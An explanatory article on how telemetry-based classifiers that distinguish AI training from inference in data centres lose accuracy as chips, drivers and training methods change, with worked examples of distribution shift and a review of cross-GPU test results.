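# Keeping compute workload classifiers accurate as chips, software and training methods change

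## What workload classifiers do and why they go out of date

A compute workload classifier is a rule or a learned model that uses measurements of the hardware to work out what kind of task a group of computers is running, without reading the program or its data. A workload is one computing task on given hardware, such as training a language model on several thousand chips. These chips are accelerators, designed for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best known.

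The most important distinction for governance is between training and inference. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by learning from data. Inference runs the model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions. Both consist largely of matrix multiplications and can run on the same chips, so overall hardware usage often does not distinguish them. The timing of the activity is more useful. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model computes its output for a batch of data. A backward pass then computes how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The step ends by updating the parameters, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times with little variation. Inference has no backward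 pass, and its load follows demand. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of the part cloud companies could play in AI regulation, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) therefore expect a chip's computing cores to be evenly busy during training and unevenly busy during inference.

### From telemetry to a decision

Telemetry is the measurements that hardware reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier reads nine telemetry signals once a second from Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature, memory in use, clock speed and the traffic between the chip and the rest of the computer. A single reading contains little information, so the classifier uses the readings from a window of time. A 30-second window contains 270 raw numbers.

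The next step condenses those numbers into features, each summarising one aspect of the window. One feature is mean power. Another is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a signal divided by its mean, which is low when the chip runs steadily. A third is autocorrelation, which measures how closely a signal resembles itself a few seconds earlier and is high when the chip repeats a regular cycle.

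The features then go into a random forest, a model made of many decision trees (400 in this case). Each tree sorts the window through a series of comparisons, such as whether mean power is above a certain number of watts. The forest combines the trees' results into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the window shows training. The cut-off values in these comparisons come from the examples used to build the classifier, and they stay fixed until somebody rebuilds it.

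The classifier flags every window that scores above a threshold, such as 0.5. The operator can change the threshold without retraining anything, and the best setting depends on who is using the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for undeclared training to set it low and accept more false alarms, and a cloud company to set it high to avoid troubling legitimate customers.

A classifier can also be a simple rule that a provider writes by hand, such as "more than 10,000 chips on a fast network for more than a month". Even a rule like this contains numbers that somebody chose at a particular time.

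### Counting the errors

Suppose that a provider runs 1,000 workloads, of which 100 are training runs, and that the classifier produces these (invented) results:

| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other workloads | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags (95 of 100, or 95%). The false-positive rate is the share of other workloads that it wrongly flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged workloads that are true cases (95 of 140, or about 68%). Accuracy, the figure research papers most often lead with, is the share of all workloads that the classifier gets right (950 of 1,000, or 95%).

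A classifier that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about nearly a third of the workloads it flags as training when only 10% of all workloads are training. The many other workloads create many chances for a false alarm. Recall is measured only on training workloads and the false-positive rate only on the others, but precision depends on prevalence, the share of all workloads that are training. A precision figure from a laboratory collection with plentiful training runs is therefore a poor guide to precision in a data centre where they are rare.

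### What a cloud provider can see

How well a workload classifier works depends on the measurements available. Heim and colleagues sorted the technical data that a provider might hold about its customers' workloads into levels, from invoices to source code. They use "node" to mean a single computer, usually with several accelerators, and "cluster" to mean a group of linked nodes.

| Level | Examples | Availability in early 2024 |
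|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Providers hold it already, to charge customers |
| Cluster | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Providers hold it already, to keep the service healthy |
| Node | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Existing tools can collect it, and some providers do |
| Code and data | Program, training data, training settings | Providers cannot normally inspect it, by design |

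Billing data supports only coarse judgements, but they are useful. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. Very few customers rent anything near that much computing power, and a provider can identify them from its invoices. The invoices don't show whether such a customer used the time for one large training run, a dozen small ones, or serving a finished model to the public.

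Cluster and node data can narrow that down. Large training runs need high bandwidth between nodes, and different ways of dividing a model among chips produce different patterns of traffic. Numerical precision is another clue, since AI workloads commonly use shorter, less exact numbers than scientific computing does. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and the providers said they often collect this kind of data already to tune their services.

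Compute providers' contracts and security designs prevent them from reading customers' code and data, which would be enough to answer most questions about a workload. Customers with trade secrets want this restriction. Providers therefore classify workloads from telemetry, which is less certain but doesn't require reading the customer's code or data.

### What governance would use it for

Operators of computing centres had reasons to classify workloads before regulators took an interest, mainly to match jobs to suitable hardware and waste less of it. The use of classifiers in governance grew out of rules that treat training runs above a certain size differently from other computing. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until it was rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, together with their cybersecurity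 practices. It also required owners of very large clusters to report them. An inspector can count physical clusters, but the duty to report a training run depended on what the chips were doing, since the same chips performing the same number of operations for inference would not have triggered it. Checking a report of a training run, or noticing that one is missing, therefore requires a way to distinguish training from inference.

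In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a companion rule for US cloud providers. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), providers would have to identify their foreign customers and report transactions with foreign persons that could result in the training of a large model usable for malicious cyber activity. In the Federal Register text carried by Justia (2024), the department reasoned that foreign actors could rent large-scale computing to train models that assist or automate such activity. Heim and colleagues read the proposal as also asking providers to verify whether a foreign customer is running a training workload with particular technical properties, which is effectively workload classification. The policy database AGORA lists the rule, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, as proposed and not enacted.

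Interest in the method has continued since the executive order ended. Rahman and Tajdari list several proposals that depend on it, including an international agreement under which states would monitor, restrict or prohibit training above certain thresholds but leave inference unrestricted. They argue that registering and locating chips is not enough for such an agreement unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) adds two less contentious uses, which are tracking how a country's use of computing power changes and keeping an audit trail of how developers built powerful models.

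### The MIT Supercloud results

Much of the early confidence in workload classification comes from one public dataset. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released telemetry from 3,430 labelled jobs run on Nvidia V100 chips, each with 32 gigabytes of memory, in a research cluster at MIT. Every job trained a neural network from one of ten families, which the researchers divided into 26 classes. They invited others to identify each job's class from about 60 seconds of readings from seven GPU sensors. Their best baseline, a random forest that used how the sensor readings varied together, reached 93.02% accuracy on a minute from the middle of each job but only 81.80% on the first minute. The researchers think accuracy was lower at the start probably because jobs begin by loading and preparing data, which looks similar whatever the network.

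Later that year, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) raised accuracy to 95% or more in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*. They used the whole length of each job instead of the single minute used in the earlier work. They divided each job into windows and took the mean or standard deviation of each window.

That 95% became a reference point for governance, but it is easy to overinterpret. All the labelled jobs were training runs, so the classifiers learned to tell one network from another, not training from inference. The test was also easier than it looks, because Weiss and colleagues divided the data between building and testing by recording rather than by job. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs yielded 19,481 separate recordings. A classifier could therefore be built on a recording from one GPU and tested on a nearly identical recording from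 another GPU running the same job.

Heim and colleagues cited the result as encouraging but said that it, and similar results from other computing centres, might not hold for frontier AI in commercial data centres. Researchers had mostly produced the labelled data by running the workloads themselves, with more uniform software and datasets than real customers would use, and the studies covered few hardware configurations and scales. Even if the accuracy did carry over, a 5% error rate might be too high when an error can mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

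At the 95% recall and 5% false-positive rate in the table above, most flags would be wrong if the training runs sought were rare. If they made up 100 of 10,000 workloads, the classifier would flag 95 of them and 495 others. Precision would fall to 16%, and about five out of six reports to the regulator would be wrong. Precision improves a good deal if the provider first excludes every customer without enough chips for a frontier training run, as Heim and colleagues recommend, because training is far more common among the few who remain. They also suggest combining the classifier with customers' own declarations and follow-up enquiries, so that a flag starts an investigation rather than settling it. The 5% false-positive rate is a serious objection to automatic reporting, but a much weaker one to using a classifier as a first filter.

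### Why a classifier ages

Differences between research and commercial clusters affect a classifier from the day it goes into service, and other differences build up afterwards. Heim and colleagues described this problem early on, in their list of technical challenges. They explained that a workload's signature, meaning the pattern of readings typical of its class, depends on the model's architecture and training algorithm, both of which are likely to change. Progress within a single type of model also changes the signature, for instance when engineers find ways to keep the chips busier or to train with less memory. They concluded that regulators and providers must track changes in algorithms and hardware and update their classifiers to match. Reuel and colleagues wrote that any technique would have to account for changes over time in hardware, software packages and the specific algorithms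 in AI workloads.

The training signature that Heim and colleagues sketched, which they deliberately dated to 2024, shows this dependence. They expected frontier training that year to involve tens of thousands of accelerators, fairly constant utilisation, certain patterns of communication within and between nodes, and little traffic with the outside world. All four features reflect how engineers trained models at the time, with the chips and software then on sale, and none is inherent to training.

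The MIT data shows how quickly such a description can go out of date. Its language models are BERT and DistilBERT, which are small by later standards and were not built to generate text, so a classifier trained on this data has not been trained on any examples of modern chatbot training. Memory use on the V100s in the collection could not exceed 32 gigabytes, whereas Nvidia's B200, the newest data-centre chip that Rahman and Tajdari tested, has 192. Weiss and colleagues scaled each reading so that the smallest value in their training data became 0 and the largest became 1. A B200 with 150 gigabytes in use would produce a value above 4, far outside the range in the training data. The classifier would still return an answer, because this kind of classifier has to pick one of its known classes.

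Ordinary technical change degrades a classifier even when every customer is honest. Deliberate disguise of workloads is a separate problem with its own literature. The loss of accuracy can also go unnoticed. The MIT researchers knew the right answer for each job because they had started the jobs themselves. In a commercial data centre, usually only the customer knows what is running, so the provider has no list of correct answers to check the classifier against.

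## Kinds of distribution shift

A workload classifier loses accuracy when the data it receives differs from the data its developers used to build it. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift, and the resulting loss of accuracy over time is classifier drift. A provider's options for detecting and correcting a shift depend on which part of the data has changed.

Let x stand for the classifier's input (a power reading, or a whole set of features) and y for the true class of the workload. Four quantities then describe the data:

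- P(x) is how often each input occurs.
- P(y) is the share of workloads in each class. For training, this is the prevalence.
- P(x|y) is how often each input occurs within a class, such as the spread of power readings among training runs.
- P(y|x) is the probability of a class given an input, such as the chance that a workload drawing 560 watts is training. A classifier's score is an estimate of this quantity.

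The four are linked because P(y|x) × P(x) and P(x|y) × P(y) both equal the probability that a given input and class occur together. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) point out in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that a change in any one of them therefore forces a change in at least one other. The standard kinds of shift differ mainly in which of the four stay fixed.

In covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input), P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a public smoking ban, which changes how much people smoke but not the cancer risk of a person with a given smoking habit. In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. A provider that gains many inference customers experiences label shift if each class of workload draws the same power as before. In concept shift, the same input comes to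 indicate a different class. The table, simplified from one in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), compares the three.

| Kind | P(x) | P(y) | P(x∣y) | P(y∣x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | may change | changes | fixed |
| Label shift | changes | changes | fixed | changes |
| Concept shift | may change | may change | changes | changes |

Label shift also changes P(y|x), because an ambiguous reading is more likely to come from inference once inference is more common. But P(x|y) stays fixed, so a provider that knows the new prevalence can calculate the effect. Under concept shift, knowing the prevalence isn't enough, because the old data contains no information about the new relationship between inputs and classes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* notes that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in that relationship.

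Covariate shift lowers a classifier's accuracy when the new workloads fall mostly where training examples were scarce, even though P(y|x) is the same. Storkey argues that the shift is harmless for a model that has P(y|x) right everywhere, but real classifiers fit best where they had the most examples.

### One chip upgrade, two kinds of shift

An invented example shows how much the choice of measurements matters. Suppose a classifier uses a single feature, average power, and flags every workload above 500 watts (W) as training. On the old chip, training draws 600 W on average and inference 400 W, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 50 W. The threshold is two standard deviations from both averages, so the rule wrongly flags 2.3% of inference and misses 2.3% of training. Then the provider installs a new chip on which both averages and the standard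 deviation are 1.4 times as large.

| | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Training, average | 600 W | 840 W |
| Inference, average | 400 W | 560 W |
| Standard deviation | 50 W | 70 W |
| Inference wrongly flagged at 500 W | 2.3% | 80% |
| Training missed at 500 W | 2.3% | almost none |

The average inference workload now draws more than the threshold, and the rule flags about 80% of inference as training. It also catches nearly every training run, so a provider that tested it only on known training runs would think the rule had improved.

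If the provider records only power, the change of chip causes concept shift. For example, if training and inference are equally common, a workload with a reading of 560 W has a 99% probability of being training on the old chip, but a probability below 0.1% on the new one.

Now suppose that the provider also records the type of chip. The input is then a pair, such as "560 W, old chip", and that pair still indicates training with a probability of 99%. The relationship still holds wherever the provider had examples. This is covariate shift into an unseen region, because P(x) has changed to include pairs with "new chip", which never occurred in the old data.

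Calling a change covariate shift assumes that P(y|x) stays fixed, which the old data cannot confirm for inputs outside the region it covers. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value in this case, because the old data is compatible with any P(y|x) for those inputs. Their alternative pairs each new input mostly with nearby old inputs and compares the class probabilities within the pairs. This measure has a definite value, but estimating it requires labelled examples from both the old and new data, and a provider that has just installed a new chip may have no labelled examples from that chip.

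Recording the chip type is more useful when the old data already covers both chips. Suppose that 90% of the workloads used to build the classifier ran on the old chip and 10% on the new one, and that the provider later reverses those proportions. A classifier that uses power and chip type needs no change, because the probability of training for each combination of the two stays the same. A classifier that uses power alone does need to change, because the probability that a 560 W workload is training falls from 89% to 10%. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) proves that, in general, dropping information from the inputs can turn covariate shift into a harder kind of shift, whereas label shift remains label shift whatever is dropped. Bayram and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for a cause of change that the recorded data leaves out. Chip type is a hidden context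 that a provider can easily record, since it already bills customers by chip type.

Dividing each reading by the chip's rated power, the continuous draw the manufacturer designs it for, removes the shift altogether if rated power also rose by a factor of 1.4, say from 700 W to 980 W. Training then averages 0.86 of rated power on both chips and inference 0.57. The old threshold becomes 0.71, and both error rates return to 2.3%. This works only because rated power rose in the same proportion as the readings. If it had risen by a factor of 1.2, the rule would still flag 28% of inference, so only measurements on real chips can show whether such a correction holds.

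### Label shift and the value of a flag

Because precision depends on prevalence, label shift can make a classifier's flags far less trustworthy while its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. The exact relationship is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

For a classifier with a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 3%, the results are:

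| Prevalence of training | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 98% |
| 10% | 79% | 97% |
| 1% | 25% | 97% |

Accuracy hardly changes while precision collapses, so a provider that monitored accuracy alone would miss the problem.

The best threshold also changes. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) demonstrates this with two overlapping bell curves, and the same happens with the old chip in the power example. When training and inference workloads are equally common, a threshold of 500 W produces the fewest errors. When only 1% of workloads are training, the best threshold is about 557 W. Raising the threshold to that level increases precision from 30% to 91% but lowers recall from 98% to 80%, and a regulator looking for rare undeclared runs might not accept the lower recall. A provider that knows the new prevalence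 can adjust the scores in this way without retraining the classifier.

### New classes and new definitions

Sometimes a workload belongs to none of the classes in the old data. Bayram and colleagues list this as "concept-evolution", and the disappearance of a class as "concept deletion". In one sense a new class is an extreme label shift, since its share rises from zero, but the usual label shift calculation fails because the old data has no P(x|y) for that class.

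Suppose a customer starts running physics simulations that average 650 W on the old chip, with the same standard deviation of 50 W. The rule would wrongly flag nearly all of them as training. If they averaged 400 W, it would wrongly pass nearly all of them as inference. Open-set classification allows a third answer, "none of the known classes", for inputs unlike any in the old data. But if a simulation draws 600 W, a classifier that uses only power can't distinguish it from training, and the provider would need another measurement.

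Class definitions can also change. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses the term "annotation shift" for cases in which the people who label the data change their definitions, and warns that correcting it can require relabelling part of the data. A regulator could cause the same shift for workload classifiers by deciding that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) no longer counts as training. P(y|x) would then change immediately, even if every chip drew the same power as before.

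### Conflicting names

Researchers do not agree on what to call these changes. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) uses "virtual drift" for a change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x) the same. *Towards Continually Learning Application Performance Models* (Sinurat, Gunawi and colleagues, 2023) uses "virtual concept drift" for a change in P(y) and "domain drift" for a change in P(x). "Concept drift" can mean any change in the data or only a change in P(y|x), and Bayram and colleagues found that some researchers use "concept shift" for any sudden change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a definition of "covariate shift" under which P(y|x) changes, although the term usually means that P(y|x) stays the same. It is therefore safer to compare studies using the formulas they give for each change.

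The disagreement affects how researchers would describe a new chip. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate problems in which the inputs determine the class from problems in which the class determines the inputs, as a disease determines its symptoms. They use "covariate shift" only for the first kind. Workload classification is the second kind, because the job causes the power draw, so by their definitions the chip upgrade is concept shift, because P(x|y) changed and P(y) did not. The covariate-shift reading above relies on the looser definition that Tasche uses, which depends only on the probabilities.

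Storkey calls a change in measurement "domain shift", and *Causality matters in medical imaging* uses "acquisition shift" for the change when images come from a different scanner. A new chip is much like a new scanner in that it may report power through different sensors. But it may also draw different power for the same job, whereas a new scanner doesn't change the body it images.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

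Any of these shifts can happen quickly or slowly. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes a change by its start and end points. In a sudden change, these points coincide, as when a provider installs the same software upgrade on every machine at once.

In a gradual change, old and new conditions exist side by side while the new ones become more common, as when a provider replaces its chips rack by rack. In the power example, the share of inference workloads wrongly flagged would rise from 2.3% to about 10% once a tenth of them ran on the new chip. The first few unusual readings are easy to mistake for random noise, as *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) observes.

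Some authors treat incremental change as a separate kind of shift, in which conditions move in small steps with no clear boundary between old and new. Suppose engineers keep making inference software busier, so that its average power on the old chip rises by 5 W a month. The false-positive rate rises from 2.3% to 2.9% in the first month, a change few providers would notice, and reaches 16% after ten months.

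Recurring change brings back earlier conditions. For example, training might take up a larger share of a cluster every night, when fewer users send requests to the models it hosts. Discarding old data after each change would be a mistake, because the provider will need it when those conditions return.

Sinurat and colleagues measured how forgetting affects accuracy, using data from Cori, a supercomputer at the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center. Their models used measurements of system load to predict how fast eight applications would read and write data, in ten bands from slow to fast. Two major software upgrades split the data into three periods, each with a different relationship between load and speed. When the researchers kept training one model on each new period's data, it reached 88% accuracy on the third period's training data but averaged only 37% across all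 three periods. Training a fresh model on a balanced store of old and new examples raised the average to 62%. The software version was the hidden context here, because the researchers had to get the upgrade dates by hand from the system's operators.

### Dividing up a model's error

Distribution shift causes only some of a model's errors, and collecting more data fixes only some of them. *A Taxonomy of Error Sources in HPC I/O Machine Learning Models* (Isakov, Currier and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for separating the causes. Its models predicted a job's I/O throughput, the speed at which the job reads and writes stored data. The paper's percentages for each cause therefore do not carry over to workload classifiers, but the method is also useful for them. The study used about 100,000 jobs from Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, and 1.1 million from Cori.

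One approach is to treat the error on a job as the sum of five parts. Application error comes from a poor model of how the program behaves. System error comes from ignoring changes that affect every job on the machine, such as failing parts or updated software. Out-of-distribution error comes from jobs unlike those in the training data. Contention error comes from other jobs competing for the same resources, and noise is random variation that no model can predict.

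| Source of error | What the researchers measured | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Best tuned model on Theta had a median error of 10.51%, against an estimated minimum of 10.01% | Tuning the model |
| System | Adding each job's start time cut the error by 30.8% on Theta and 40% on Cori | Logs of the system's condition |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.7% of jobs on Theta caused 2.4% of the error; on Cori such jobs caused 2.1% | More examples of rare and new jobs |
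| Contention and noise | Throughput stayed within 5.71% of the prediction on Theta, and 7.21% on Cori, 68% of the time | Very detailed logs for contention; nothing for noise |

The first test used duplicates, which are jobs from the same application with identical recorded features. No model can tell duplicates apart, so at best it can predict their average speed, and the spread around that average sets a minimum error. The second test added each job's start time so that a model could learn when the whole machine had been running slowly. Such a model cannot predict future slowdowns, but it shows how much of the error slowdowns account for. On Cori, adding the start time lowered the median error from 16.49% to 10.02%, and a model with storage system logs did about as well, at 9.96%.

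Isakov and colleagues identified unfamiliar jobs by training a varied group of neural networks and looking for jobs on which the networks disagreed. They estimated contention and noise together, from duplicate jobs that started at the same moment. The estimates for the five parts leave 32.9% of the error unexplained on Theta and 13.5% on Cori.

The small out-of-distribution share comes from test jobs that ran in the same period as the training jobs, so it doesn't show that a model will stay accurate as it ages. When the researchers trained a model on jobs from January 2018 to July 2019 and tested it on later ones, its error rose sharply.

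Collecting data on more jobs mainly reduces out-of-distribution error, while taking more measurements of each job reduces system error and, if collecting them is practical, some of the error from contention. In the power example, a million extra workloads from the old chip would not lower its 2.3% error rates, because the two classes overlap in power and only another measurement could separate them. The 80% false-positive rate on the new chip is much easier to fix, because the provider only needs enough labelled workloads from that chip to locate the two averages and move the threshold to 700 W, which brings the rate back down to 2.3%.

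## When the chips change

A chip upgrade changes many of a classifier's inputs at once, usually in different proportions. Power is the most visible example. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang et al., 2026), a study of how workloads draw power on GPUs, reports that rated power rose from 300 W to more than 1,400 W per chip within four generations of AMD and Nvidia products. A fixed threshold in watts, like the 500 W rule in the earlier example, cannot work for chips whose rated power differs that much.

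When a new chip has more memory, the memory counter can reach higher values, and customers change what they run because the chip can hold a larger model or more examples per training step. But new number formats can reduce memory use. The parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes (GB) as 16-bit numbers and 70 GB as 8-bit numbers, so customers are more likely to run the model in 8-bit form on a chip that handles 8-bit arithmetic well.

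Higher clock speeds and more computing cores shorten each training step, which changes every feature that depends on timing. Changes to the links between chips can also affect features that measure data traffic. The nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari use cover traffic over PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of its computer, but not over NVLink, Nvidia's faster direct link. If a new design moves data from PCIe to another link, the PCIe reading falls even though the job exchanges as much data as before.

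### Counters that change meaning

A counter with the same name can measure something different on a new chip. Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi, which displays telemetry from its GPUs, defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of the last sample period in which at least one program was running on the chip, so a small program that occupies a few cores can produce a reading of 100%. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product.

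Some readings disappear altogether. Rahman and Tajdari describe their counters as always available on recent Nvidia GPUs, but according to the manual, software cannot currently query GPU or memory utilisation in multi-instance mode, which divides one chip among several users. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that virtualisation in general hides low-level telemetry and that accelerators lack standard measurement interfaces.

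Temperature readings are often missing on modules that rely on passive cooling or the server's fans. Some chips also report how far they are below their maximum operating temperature, a number that falls as the chip heats up. Memory readings are less reliable on systems where the operating system, rather than Nvidia's driver, manages the GPU's memory. The operating system typically keeps memory allocated after a program ends, so the next program's reading can be high because of a training run that has already finished.

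Power readings differ in how much of the time they cover. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs with a program that switched between high and low power at a controlled rate. They then calculated which averaging window best reproduced the values each GPU reported.

| GPU | New reading every | Each reading averages |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal and Volta generations, including the V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
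| Turing generation | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, default reading | 100 ms | 1,000 ms |
| H100, "instant" reading | 100 ms | 25 ms |

A classifier that takes one reading a second therefore gets a 25-millisecond snapshot from an A100, but an average over the whole second from an H100 on its default setting. If a job alternates between 200 W and 400 W several times a second, with equal time at each level, the one-second average stays close to 300 W and its coefficient of variation is almost zero. The snapshots mostly catch either 200 W or 400 W, which gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.33. A feature meant to capture steadiness therefore differs between the two chips even though the job's true power is the same.

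A driver update can have the same effect on a chip that is already installed. Yang and colleagues found that on Ada GPUs and most Ampere models other than the A100, one 2023 driver version shortened the default window from one second to 100 milliseconds, and later versions restored it. They also found errors of roughly 5% in either direction, which varied from card to card. At 700 W, a 5% error is 35 W, so two GPUs of the same model can report noticeably different power for the same work.

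Some data-centre chips can also even out their own power draw to protect the electricity supply from sudden swings, a feature Nvidia calls power smoothing. The operator sets a minimum power draw and limits how quickly the draw rises and falls. In the manual's example, a 50% floor on a module with a 1,000 W maximum keeps power at or above 500 W. If a training job had alternated between 300 W and 1,000 W, spending equal time at each, it would now alternate between 500 W and 1,000 W, and its coefficient of variation would fall from 0.54 to 0.33.

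### Testing a classifier on an unseen chip

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a classifier works on a chip it was not trained on. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other computing on nine Nvidia GPU models, three for consumers and six for data centres. Their nine counters include GPU utilisation and memory utilisation.

They calculated 166 features from each window of readings. Of these, 117 are summary statistics such as the mean, the percentiles and the coefficient of variation, with 13 for each of the nine counters. Another 15 measure the autocorrelation of utilisation, power and memory use at delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 readings. The rest include ratios between counters, the rate at which memory use grows, the strength of repeating cycles in power and the share of time the chip is idle.

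When trained on data from all nine GPU models, the random forest correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second windows from runs held out of training, with 98.9% recall and a 3.1% false-positive rate. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, reached only 89.8%, so combinations of features carry much of the information. The 98.2% is not directly comparable with the scores for transfer between chips, because it covers almost every run in the collection, including deliberately difficult ones, while the paper discusses transfer in terms of ordinary workloads.

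The researchers next built classifiers on one GPU model at a time and tested each on the other models. Accuracy was consistently above 90% when both GPUs were data-centre models. Classifiers built on a consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs, which is worse than always giving the more common answer.

Finally, they built a classifier on runs from eight GPU models and tested it on runs from the ninth. The table compares those scores with the scores from building and testing a classifier on separate runs from the same GPU model.

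| GPU | Memory | Built on the same GPU model | Built on the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4050 (laptop) | 6 GB | 95.14% | 100% |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 99.93% | 100% |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 97.57% | 100% |
| A100 | 40 GB | 100% | 100% |
| A100 | 80 GB | 100% | 100% |
| H100 | 80 GB | 99.43% | 100% |
| H100 NVL | 94 GB | 99.52% | 100% |
| H200 | 141 GB | 99.73% | 100% |
| B200 | 192 GB | 99.55% | 99.80% |

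The paper's text gives the B200's score as 99.4% instead of 99.80%, but either figure is far above what many of the single-GPU classifiers achieved, probably because the data was more varied. A classifier built on one chip can rely on cut-offs in watts and megabytes that happen to suit that chip, but most of those cut-offs don't work across eight chips with very different power and memory.

### Why the second stage ignores levels

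For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari divide the classification into two stages. The first forest separates AI workloads from other computing, and it uses all the features because memory use and power levels help with that distinction. The second forest distinguishes training from inference and receives no means, percentiles, minimums, maximums or ranges for power, memory or clock speed. The researchers removed these absolute measures so that the forest could not rely on levels specific to particular chips and models.

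A job that alternates evenly between 400 W and 600 W has a mean power draw of 500 W, a standard deviation of 100 W and a coefficient of variation of 0.2. On a chip that draws 1.4 times as much power, the mean is 700 W and the standard deviation 140 W, so the coefficient of variation is still 0.2. Autocorrelation doesn't change either, because multiplying every reading by the same number preserves the pattern. If the new chip also draws a constant extra 100 W, the mean rises to 800 W and the coefficient of variation falls to 0.175, but autocorrelation still doesn't change.

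The effect of chip speed is harder to remove. Suppose power is read once a second and rises and falls in a smooth wave with each training step. If a step takes ten seconds, each reading is at the opposite point in the cycle from the reading five seconds earlier, so autocorrelation at a delay of five readings is close to −1. On a chip that is twice as fast, the step takes five seconds and the same feature is close to +1. Once a step takes less than two seconds, one reading a second is too slow to follow the cycle.

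The paper's chart of transfer between GPUs shows a single forest, not the two-stage version, so it is unclear how much removing levels contributes to accuracy on new chips. In the pooled test, five-second windows gave 98.15% accuracy, almost the same as 30-second windows. Five readings are too few to calculate autocorrelation at delays of five or more, so the classifier probably relied largely on levels and very short-term variation. The first stage of the two-stage version still depends on levels, so a physics simulation on a powerful new chip could resemble AI work on an older one. The second stage would then have to label it as training or inference.

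### Measuring relative to a chip's limits

Another option is to keep the levels but divide them by the chip's limits, as in the earlier rated-power example. Jain and colleagues do this with each power reading before they group workloads. This reduces the differences between chips but doesn't eliminate them. In their measurements, inference with the language model Llama 3 briefly drew up to 450 W on AMD's MI210, rated at 300 W, and 1,290 W on the MI300X, rated at 750 W. These peaks were about 1.5 and 1.7 times rated power (the paper gives the first ratio as 1.4), so a cut-off at 1.6 would classify the same workload differently on two chips from the same vendor.

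Dividing memory use by a chip's memory capacity can make the same workload look different on different chips. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters needs 14 GB to store them on any chip, but that is 35% of the smaller A100's memory and 7% of the B200's. If engineers tune a training job to fill the memory, the percentage stays stable and the number of gigabytes rises on chips with more memory. A classifier may therefore need both gigabytes and percentages, along with examples that show when each is useful.

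The power limit can also change. On modules that combine a GPU with an Nvidia CPU, Nvidia defines a "base power" that the GPU can exceed by taking available power from the CPU. A provider that divides the GPU's power draw by base power would get readings that depend partly on how busy the CPU is.

### Can one classifier serve every new chip?

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a regulator with telemetry from a variety of GPUs could build one classifier and use it at any site, even on GPU models missing from that telemetry. The scores for held-out chips support this only if the held-out chip differs from the other eight about as much as a future chip would. Most of the nine are more similar to the others than that. When the researchers tested on one version of the A100, the other version was still in the training data, and the H200 has the same architecture as both H100 models. The test also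 ignores the order in which chips came out. The classifier tested on the A100 had been trained on data from the A100's successors, and no such data would exist for a newly released chip.

The B200 comes closest to a real upgrade because it is the only data-centre Blackwell GPU in the study and has the most memory. It had the lowest score even though two consumer Blackwell GPUs remained in the data, but an error rate between 0.2% and 0.6% is very good. The laptop GPU scored 100% with 6 GB of memory, far less than any of the others, so an unfamiliar memory size evidently did little harm by itself.

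The test may have been easier than these scores suggest, because the classifier had probably seen the workloads before. The researchers kept all the windows from each run together, but a run is only one execution of a workload, and they report 1,404 runs of 162 workloads, or about nine runs each. They also say that memory limits kept some workloads off some GPUs, which implies that many others ran on several. A classifier tested on the B200 had therefore probably learned from the same workloads on the H200.

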